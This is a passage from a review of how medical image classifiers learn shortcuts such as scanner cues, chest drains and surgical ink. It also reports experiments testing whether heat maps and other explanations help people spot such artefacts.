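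| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the held-out test when an image's origin revealed more about the diagnosis, but it did not improve on the Indiana images. Those included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance.

Using a model at only one hospital would not remove such cues. Another network could tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers learned afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were also in inverted colours, with air showing as white, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through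 the images themselves.

Some of the same researchers later measured how much of a model's score came from traces like these. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays, along with details of each patient and of how the hospital had handled the image. The study's networks could predict all of these details from the X-ray better than chance. They identified the scanner model perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but detected fractures with an AUC of only 0.78.

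Most of the details were associated with fractures, because staff treat a patient differently when they suspect one. For example, a doctor may mark the X-ray order as a priority. A model given only the details of how the hospital had handled the X-ray, without the image itself, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

Badgeley and colleagues then compared the X-rays showing fractures with different sets of X-rays without fractures. In each successive set, the patients more closely resembled those with fractures.

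| How the patients without fractures were similar | AUC of the fracture model |
|---|---|
| Not at all (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, priority and other hospital details | 0.52 |

In the last comparison the model did no better than guessing, so it had relied mainly on these details. By contrast, a hip-fracture detector built by another group kept an AUC of 0.99 in the same kind of matched test, although fewer details were available for matching.

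Some of the details are legitimate evidence, since old age and a recent fall do make a fracture more likely. But the doctor already knows the patient's age, and she may count it twice if the model's prediction also partly reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combined the model's prediction with the patient's details without knowing that they overlapped. This simulated doctor achieved an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on the image and the details together.

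Differences between machines can also have milder effects. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. When models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one way of scanning were tested on scans from another, their AUC fell by an average of 0.05. This may be only because cancers look different on another machine.

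### Traces of treatment and suspicion

Other artefacts come from ordinary medical care, so they appear in many hospitals. When a lung collapses because air has leaked into the space around it, doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" therefore show patients already treated with a drain, which is easy to see even when the collapse is subtle.

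In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on the NIH images and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. A radiologist then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The model's AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

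This weakness did not show in the overall AUC of 0.87 because most of the patients had drains. Patients without a drain also need the model most, because a collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

As with the asthma rule, external validation might not reveal this shortcut. Zech and colleagues had warned a year earlier that a model exploiting common medical practice may do well at new hospitals and still be of little use, for example in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains.

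The ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions is a similar trace. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether violet surgical ink affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. According to DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, Winkler and colleagues compared the classifier's output before and after the ink was applied to the skin, and found that the classifier relied partly on the ink. This is strong evidence because the lesion was the same both times.

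A later study by Winkler's group, summarised by Physician's Weekly, added scale bars to pictures of skin lesions. The classifier still found about as many melanomas, but with four of the scale bars tested, it recognised only 0% to 43.9% of harmless lesions as harmless.

### Sources that matched the diagnosis

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that detected the disease very accurately from chest X-rays. Their X-rays of infected patients typically came from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the collections also distinguished infected patients from uninfected ones.

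DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this kind. They trained one on 408 X-rays of infected patients, collected mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 NIH X-rays of uninfected patients. They trained another on images from a single region of Spain, which they expected to contain fewer misleading differences. Both had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images. On each other's data, one fell to 0.70 and the other to 0.76.

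They then looked for the cause using heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but also often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows that authors had added to published figures, and the edges of the image. They also trained a generative model to turn an uninfected patient's X-ray into one that looked as if it came from the infected collection, and vice versa. The model made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does, but it also changed the markers and the borders.

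Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand, first swapping the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The detector's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about 0.0001% to about 50% for the uninfected patient, but fell only from 99.995% to 98.8% for the infected one. They also moved another uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the X-rays of infected patients, and the probability rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%. Each change had a significantly larger effect than similar edits with random patches of the same size. These edits show that the detectors could respond to markers and positioning, but they covered too few images to measure how often this decided a prediction.

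The scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may still overstate how well the detectors recognise the disease, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, almost as well in the other dataset as in the one they were trained on. If men were more likely to be infected in both places, a detector could gain accuracy in both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of the disease.

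These detectors were reconstructions of published designs, and the pneumonia and hip-fracture models were research models too. Of the classifiers described so far, only the one in the ink study was an approved product.

### What exposed each artefact

In these five cases, researchers became suspicious for different reasons.

| Artefact | What came first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital cues in pneumonia X-rays | External validation | Heat maps picked out the metal tokens, and people noticed the inverted colours by looking at the images |
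| Scanner and hospital routine in hip X-rays | Knowledge of how hospitals order and take X-rays | A test on matched patients |
| Chest drains | A radiologist reviewing the model's errors | Separate scores with and without a drain |
| Surgical ink | Suspicion of the ink | A comparison with and without ink |
| Markers and positioning in COVID-19 X-rays | External validation | Heat maps, generated images and edits by hand |

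None of these studies relied on a saliency map for the first sign of a problem. In the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies, heat maps helped to locate a cue after other evidence pointed to a problem. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* likewise reports that the researchers set out to identify the shortcuts after they saw the scores drop on new datasets.

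External validation revealed a problem without anyone having to suspect a particular artefact, but it could not identify the cause. A physician's knowledge was most useful for chest drains, where the overall score did not show the problem. The radiologist had to recognise the tube, know that it was a treatment, and realise that untreated patients mattered more. Someone without medical training might have seen the tube and assumed it was a reasonable sign of a collapsed lung.

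The order in the table is inferred from the published accounts, and the real history may be less tidy. Zech and colleagues were citing an earlier observation when they mentioned chest drains in 2018, so the radiologist who reviewed the errors may already have been looking for drains.

### Altering an image until the prediction changes

A heat map can point to a metal token because the token has a location. It is much less useful for a feature that covers the whole picture, such as a pink tint, or for telling apart two features in the same place, such as a lesion's colour and its pattern. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) developed an audit for such features and applied it to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions. Two came from smartphone apps, two came from academic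 research, and the fifth imitated the winner of a public competition.

For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative models to make two altered versions of any picture, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. They also trained the models to keep the new pictures realistic and close to the original. They modified an existing method so that the models would change a feature only if doing so moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Otherwise, a dermatologist might notice a difference that had nothing to do with the prediction.

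Two dermatologists then separately examined thousands of these pictures in random order, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they said which picture looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The researchers counted how often each feature differed and which version had more of it. If the "malignant" version usually had a darker lesion, for example, the classifier was using darkness as a sign of cancer.

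The results included medically sound features, features of doubtful relevance and some that were almost certainly spurious.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Medical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Nearly always towards melanoma | Sound |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards melanoma in three classifiers, on magnified images | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion, or a blue-white veil over it | Typically towards melanoma | Sound |
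| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction depended on the classifier | Doubtful: may reflect age or sun exposure, but absent from diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on magnified images, sometimes towards melanoma on ordinary photographs | Doubtful: may indicate the part of the body |
| Grooves in the surrounding skin | Towards benign in two classifiers | Doubtful: may indicate age, sun exposure or the part of the body |
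| Lighting and colour balance, such as a pink tint | Direction depended on the classifier | Almost certainly spurious |

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. It is a sound feature for identifying melanoma, but one classifier treated darker lesions as less likely to be melanoma. It did this only on images taken through a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, and its developers had trained it entirely on ordinary photographs.

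DeGrave and colleagues checked the pink tint independently, because software can change an image's colour and nothing else. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 magnified images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made the classifier DeepDerm more likely to output "benign" and the app Scanoma more likely to output "malignant", as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. A clinic's lighting or a phone's camera settings could therefore change the result. The researchers had no equally clean way to test most other features, such as the pigment network, so the evidence for those depends on the generative models having worked as intended.

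The audit also revealed a possible bias. The "malignant" versions of ordinary photographs often had darker surrounding skin, especially for the imitation of the competition winner, which the researchers had trained only on light skin. The generative models may not separate skin tone from lighting, so the researchers could not tell which of the two the classifiers were using. Either would be a concern, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

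In this audit, the generative model produced altered pictures showing what affected the prediction, and the dermatologists named it and judged whether it made medical sense. The audit needed both, because nobody had reason to ask about grooves in the surrounding skin before seeing the pictures, and the researchers could not have told a known sign of melanoma from a photographic artefact without the dermatologists.

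Agreement with the dermatologists was a poor guide to accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which picture looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma. All five classifiers did poorly on the one set of photographs known not to overlap with their training data.

The dermatologists could also report only the differences they noticed and could describe. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden patterns specific to the classifiers. The audit would also miss artefacts that rarely appear in the pictures, such as an adhesive patch on the skin.

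### Good averages at a second hospital

A model may fail a large group of patients even when external validation shows no drop in average performance. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented evidence of this at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there remained high. Across all the data the team studied, which also included hate speech and images of cancer tissue, the affected share ranged from 6% to 75%.

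A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the second hospital has 1,000 patients. For 750 of them, the model is right 78% of the time and its rivals 80%. For the other 250, the model is right 95% of the time and its rivals 75%. The model is then the worst available for three-quarters of the patients, but its overall accuracy is about 82%, compared with 79% for the rivals. "Worst" describes a model's rank, so being worst for 75% of patients does not indicate how much worse those patients fared.

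Models that perform best at one hospital can do worse than others on some groups of patients at a second, though developers often assume the ranking will hold. Salaudeen's algorithm, OODSelect, searches for such groups by comparing the accuracy of thousands of models in the first setting with their answers on each case in the second. It selects groups of cases that the best models from the first setting tend to get wrong. The researchers separated these from cases that are hard to classify in general. In one example, chest X-ray models with better overall scores did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs.

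One would expect this pattern from a shortcut like the one in the marker example. But OODSelect looks for the groups on which the order reverses, so its results show how large a hidden group can be, and a typical one may be much smaller. OODSelect also needs correct diagnoses from the second hospital, and someone still has to work out what the patients in a group have in common.

### Artefacts that nobody has found

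Published cases can't show how common such artefacts are, because they include only artefacts that somebody found. DeGrave writes in his dissertation that the extent of the problem "is not known". To estimate it, researchers would need to know how many classifiers people have examined properly and how many artefacts those examinations missed.

The known cases are probably also unrepresentative, because they involve things a person can see and name, such as a drain, a metal token or a line of ink. But networks can recognise a patient's race from medical scans, and DeGrave reports that researchers have looked for the cues involved without finding a clear explanation. If a classifier relied on an artefact that subtle, a physician could look at the right part of the image and still not see it.

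Hospital records can only partly replace seeing the artefact. Badgeley and colleagues could match patients by scanner because the hospital had recorded which scanner took each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that comparing groups by recorded details cannot reveal a fault in the image signal that no one logged. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the details developers have.

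A model that passes one test can still have other faults. The hip-fracture detector that kept its AUC of 0.99 on matched patients came from the same group as another with an equally high AUC, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined. The second detector found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, which radiologists are more likely to need help with. Researchers can measure how often an inspection misses an artefact only if they know the artefact is there, so they usually have to plant it themselves.

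## Do explanations reveal an artefact that nobody has been told about?

Explanations seemed to work very well in the best-known experiment with a planted fault. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

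They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one advanced course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, an attribution method that hides different parts of an image, records how the prediction changes, and shows the parts that affected it most. After seeing the explanations, they answered the questions again.

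| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as something it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nobody had told the students about the snow, but they could have worked it out from the photographs alone, because the classifier's answer matched the snow in all ten. Nearly half named the snow before seeing an explanation, and 17 already distrusted the classifier. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so the second look may have caused some of the improvement. *Two4Two* (2021) criticises this experiment, among others, for showing that a method can work but not comparing it with anything simpler, such as a set of example predictions.

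Colin and colleagues did include a comparison group in their husky experiment, described in the second section, where attributions helped people predict the classifier's answers. People shown uninformative heat maps predicted the answers less well than people shown none, so the benefit did not come just from having more to look at. But participants only had to predict answers, not say what was wrong with the classifier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes these experiments again with the same 1,150 participants, so it is not an independent replication.

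Ribeiro and colleagues also had good results with lay people and text. One classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out messages but only 57.3% on web pages about religion, because it relied on details such as message headers and authors' names. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many of these details, scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. Online workers saw the words that most influenced each classifier's answers on a few documents. They were good at choosing the classifier that would do better in the real world, although the other one had scored higher on the held-out messages.

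In a further experiment, workers took the worse classifier and deleted words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds of deletion, each taking under four minutes, the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. An author's name is easy to reject when it appears in a short list of reasons for the answer "atheism". But the workers had been asked to delete words, so they already knew that some words did not belong.

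### Planting an artefact and checking that a model uses it

Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know why demonstrations like the husky experiment succeeded while people in other studies struggled to find faults using the same kinds of explanation. They suspected that the successes depended on knowing what to look for. To test this, they needed models that they knew relied on an artefact.

The researchers used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each, they added an artefact to the training images of one class. The artefact was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, it appeared on images of children who had not yet reached puberty.

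A model does not always use an artefact in its training data, as the caption experiment in the first section showed. *AttributionLab* (2023) gives another example, in which researchers put informative objects both in the centre of each image and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects at the edge, so a heat map that left the centre unmarked would have been correct.

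Adebayo and colleagues therefore measured each model's reliance with a spurious score. Let *f*(*x*) be the class the model predicts for an image *x* without the artefact, and let *j* be the class linked to the artefact. The score is

P( *f*(*x* with the artefact) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ).

This score is the probability that adding the artefact to an image the model had put in another class moves the prediction to the linked class. Suppose a model places 100 untagged hand X-rays in age groups other than "before puberty". If pasting the tag onto them moves 90 into that group, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 for any artefact, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and every class.

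They then made three comparisons of heat maps from faulty and normal models, using a standard measure of how alike two images look. A score of 1 means the images are identical, above 0.75 is high similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak.

- The known-artefact measure uses images that contain the artefact. It compares the faulty model's heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the artefact. A high score is good.
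- The cause-for-concern measure uses images without the artefact. It compares the faulty model's heat map with a normal model's. A high score is bad, because someone inspecting such images would see nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm measure uses images that contain the artefact, and again compares the faulty model's heat map with a normal model's. A high score is bad, because a normal model would look faulty.

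The four attribution methods tested all estimate how much a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. Three gave similar results on the hand X-rays. The fourth, Guided Backpropagation, ignores some of the influences that the others include.

| Measure, hand X-rays | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
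| Known artefact (high is good) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern (high is bad) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The heat maps mostly highlighted the right place for a known tag, but not for the blurred background. Even someone who suspected the blur could therefore not have confirmed it from the heat maps.

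Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the heat maps give no sign of an unknown tag. The scores support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because on their own scale, 0.35 to 0.39 means that the faulty and normal models' heat maps looked quite different. But an inspector usually has no normal model for comparison, and a heat map can't highlight a tag that is not in the image.

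This problem affects inspectors who look only at images without the artefact. In the marker example from the first section, half the held-out images have a marker, so anyone who looked at a dozen heat maps would almost certainly see a highlighted marker. They would then have to decide whether it was a problem.

The false alarms make that decision difficult. On the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues also compared normal models' heat maps with the ideal map that highlights only the tag, and the similarity scores were between 0.73 and 0.81. With the simplest method, the normal models matched this ideal slightly better (0.76) than the faulty models (0.71). A brightly highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that a model depended on it.

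Some of this highlighting may be accurate, because the tag could make a normal model slightly more or less confident even though it rarely changes the model's answer. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a similar case with audio. The researchers added coughs to recordings of speech that a model classified by emotion. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average AUC of 0.92. In the example shown, the explanation for a model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some weight, perhaps because that model had rarely encountered coughs and they slightly affected its output.

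Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. One of these, concept scores, revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur when someone tested for them. If nobody tested for the artefact, the scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, did not differ detectably between faulty and normal models. Concept scores did produce fewer false alarms than heat maps.

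The third kind of explanation lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the test image contained the artefact, more of the listed images did too. A common check on these lists is whether the images belong to the same class as the test image. But faulty models did better on this check, so it could give an inspector false confidence.

### People told and not told about possible artefacts

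Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess models that recognised dog breeds. They told only one of two groups that the models might rely on artefacts. Participants saw a model's predictions either alone or with one kind of explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
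|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been told about artefacts did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among people who had been told, only the group shown concept scores conclusively rejected them.

The explanations still had some effect on people who had not been told about the artefact. Their median rating of the faulty models was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with no explanation, and these differences were statistically significant. With saliency maps or concept scores, they also rated the faulty models lower than the normal ones, so they may have noticed something odd without thinking it serious enough to reject the model. With influential training images, their median rating was 3 for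 both kinds of model, so these explanations may just have made them more cautious in general.

Telling people about possible artefacts was not enough on its own. Those who saw only the models' predictions knew that something might be wrong but had no good way to check. They gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 and the normal ones 3.

Concept scores may have worked best because they require less interpretation. A heat map shows a bright patch that the viewer has to interpret, while a concept score can show the word "tag" beside a number. But someone must first think to test for the tag, so this result applies only to checking for an artefact that someone already suspects.

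Only 51 of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, while 97 had some familiarity with the subject and 52 had none. The published breakdown does not cover their knowledge of dogs, but nobody needs that to see that a hospital tag is out of place on a photograph of a dog. A radiologist looking at an X-ray would know that the tag has no medical meaning, but might be so used to tags that she overlooks it. The study cannot show which effect would be stronger.

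### What heat maps miss

An inspector can also fail because the heat map is wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested this without human participants. They collected photographs of similar-looking birds and gave each one of two labels at random, so nothing about the birds could help a model predict the label. They then added an artefact to all the images with one particular label. Any model that did much better than chance had to be using the artefact.

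They tried five artefacts: a watermark, blurring, added noise, and changes in brightness or colour. Of the 100 models they trained, 70 scored above 95%. For these models, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen on the altered part of the image. None of the five methods they tested achieved this consistently. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP, the best method, gave it 69% of the attribution on average, compared with 40% for a random heat map. The other 31% went to parts of the image that carried no information about the label.

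The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This matters for the marker model, whose most dangerous mistake is to classify an ill patient as healthy because there is no marker. To reveal this, a heat map would have to highlight an empty corner. It may highlight part of the lungs instead, which the inspector could take as a sign that the model had used them.

The methods also were not consistently better at detecting artefacts that people find hard to see. SHAP was better at detecting watermarks that were more visible, and the other results showed no consistent relationship with visibility. An inspector needs the most help with faint artefacts, since she might notice an obvious one without a heat map.

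Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with text. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. A network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these words. Developers sometimes explain a network's predictions with its attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of a text. The altered words received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

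They recommend that, before inspecting a real model, developers train one that has to use a known artefact and check whether their chosen method highlights it. If the method misses a blur in this test, developers should not treat a heat map with no sign of blur as evidence that the real model ignores blurring. The test covers only artefacts that somebody has thought of, but it shows which of those the method cannot detect.

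### Users who see a faulty explanation

Even when a heat map plainly highlights the wrong thing, users may not act on it. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs, usually with a model's estimate to help them. Some also saw a heat map from one of three sources.

- Sound heat maps came from the model that made the estimates, and mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the mouth and nose.
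- Spurious heat maps came from a different model. Chu and colleagues had trained it on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so its heat maps often highlighted the background.
- Random heat maps had nothing to do with any model and highlighted areas around the border of the photograph.

| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
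| Model's estimate | 8.4 |
| Estimate and sound heat map | 8.0 |
| Estimate and spurious heat map | 8.5 |
| Estimate and random heat map | 8.7 |

The model's estimates helped, but the heat maps made no significant difference to accuracy or to how closely people followed the estimates. Participants rated how reasonable and easy to understand the explanations were, giving the sound ones an average of 5.37 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. Introducing the model as a teammate called Pat, with no explanation, gave the same average error as the sound heat maps.

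Some participants noticed the problem. One who saw random heat maps wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This was sensible, because the estimates always came from the good model, whatever heat map appeared beside them. The experiment shows that strange explanations may not stop people using a model, but it does not show that people fail to notice the strangeness. It also can't rule out a moderate effect, since the random heat maps could have moved people's guesses up to about a year and a half further from the estimates.

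More recent experiments have mostly tested related questions instead of repeating this test. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid an instruction in an AI system's explanations to check whether participants were reading them. Of those shown the instruction, 87% missed it. The researchers admit that they had hidden it too well, and people who looked only briefly still took the task seriously. But the experiment showed that most people do not read every explanation in detail, so they could easily overlook a clue that appears in only a few.

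*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether persuasive additions to an explanation could make a biased model seem fair and useful. Its 83 participants saw either a basic explanation, the same explanation with the model's accuracy figures, or a version with more such additions. As the title indicates, the additions led to unjustified support for the model. Reports on models, including models like the marker model, normally give accuracy figures.

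False explanations can also do harm when people believe them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people identified architectural styles with help from an AI system. Incorrect written explanations made people less accurate when working with the system, and worse at the task when they later worked alone. Written explanations may affect people more than heat maps do, because they make claims about the subject that a reader can learn and repeat.

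### When the whole model is readable

People can also overlook the mistakes of a model that they can read in full and that needs no post hoc explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants could see these amounts, while others saw only the prediction. The model appeared to use either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version.

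In the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,250 participants assess twelve apartments. The last two were unusual. One had three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The model priced such apartments far too high because it added the same amount for each bathroom however small the apartment was. Participants who could see this calculation corrected the mistake less than those who could not.

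The second experiment gave the same result with lower prices. In the third, people made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and the effect disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suggest that the details of the model distracted people from the apartment.

This is consistent with the success of the Münster clinicians in the fourth section, because they spent four hours examining a readable model for faults, while the apartment buyers were using a model to make a decision and its workings were only one of the things on the screen. The buyers also did better when someone told them where to look, as did the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study who received both a warning and concept scores.

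### Developers looking for faults

Developers might do better, since they look for faults as part of their job. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave 43 people with machine learning experience two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one model on the wrong images, so it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples and then said which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images.

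Without explanations, participants chose correctly 67.8% of the time. With saliency maps, the average ranged from 48.9% to 80.0%, depending on the method and on whether the maps appeared only with the examples or also with the new images. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers also created artificial maps that followed simple rules and pointed to the right answer. Even with these maps, the average was only 75.6%, which was not a significant improvement either.

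The artificial maps did help people describe the fault. About 42% of those who saw them mentioned that one model reacted to cars or other vehicles, compared with 17% of those without explanations and 13% of those with ordinary saliency maps. So people can understand what is wrong with a model without getting better at predicting its individual errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues found much the same in the study described in the second section.

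In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. If the model had found no train or bus in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Five out of six people without explanations mentioned this pattern, but only one in eight with ordinary saliency maps did. Some of the others had more elaborate theories, for example about the angle of the vehicle. With around six people in each group, these proportions are rough, but they suggest that a saliency map can draw attention away from a pattern that is obvious in the model's answers.

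The most encouraging results for developers come from Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. The researchers planted several faults in a model that recognised ten species of bird. For example, every training photograph of a Gila woodpecker included a cactus, and no photograph of another species did. They then gave 18 practitioners an hour to examine the model, using saliency maps, lists of the features it used most for each species, and notes on what a bird expert would look for.

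Two-thirds of the participants found faults. On average, participants identified 3.5 faults with suitable fixes, and the best found seven. The cactus caused visible errors because some test photographs of Gila woodpeckers did not show one. Participants could start from those errors and use the explanations to work out the cause.

Other faults caused no errors. The model recognised hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them, which worked because the test photographs had water too. Participants generally did not think to look for such faults until the researchers prompted them. Many forgot that a model could be accurate on a species for the wrong reason. Some assumed that whatever the model used when it was right must be relevant.

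A few participants found such faults by accident. While investigating an error, they saw heat maps for correct predictions on the same screen and noticed that these highlighted the background too. Others read the list of features for the whole model and were surprised to see "water" or "branch". The list worked like the words in the religion experiment, because it named the artefact and put it where it looked out of place. But to produce the list, online workers had to label what the saliency maps highlighted.

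Explanations also led some participants to the wrong conclusion. One looked at a few images, decided that the model relied too much on colour, and then found support for this in one species after another without checking for anything else. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it does not show how many faults people would have found from the errors alone.

### How the husky experiment differs from the later ones

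The husky result and the later failures are compatible, but the artefact's visibility explains only part of the difference between them. The heat maps failed to show the blurred background even to someone looking for it. They did highlight the hospital tag, which is as easy to see as snow, so visibility does not explain that failure.

The snow was also easy to guess. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites a formal argument that people's own intuitions affect what they learn from an explanation, which makes images a poor test of the explanation itself. But attributions also helped in Colin and colleagues' leaf experiment, where people were unlikely to guess that the model used features such as the veins or edge of the leaf, so guessing does not fully account for the benefit. These were real features of the leaves, though, and participants did not have to judge whether the model should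 use them.

The experiments also used different questions. Ribeiro and colleagues asked how the classifier told the animals apart, which directed attention to the features it used, and they counted any mention of snow or the background as a success. Adebayo and colleagues asked for a recommendation, so someone who noticed the tag but did not think it mattered would have counted as a failure. A few of the developers described in the third section held that view.

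Finally, the husky experiment included two mistakes that pointed directly to the snow. The practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study also did well when they had errors to investigate, but usually overlooked faults that caused none. Depending on errors is a serious limitation, as it was for slice discovery, because the strongest spurious features may cause no errors in testing. A harder version of the husky experiment would show only correct predictions and ask people whether they would use the classifier, without asking how it works.

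## Do professionals notice a faulty model when they see its explanation at work?

Most participants in the experiments with planted artefacts were students, online workers or developers. A physician has an advantage over them because she knows that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia and can object when a heat map highlights a patient's bones. But unlike the clinicians in Münster, whose main concern was checking the model, she usually sees the heat map while trying to diagnose someone.

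### A trial with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read about nine patients' cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working well enough. An online survey gave the patients' symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

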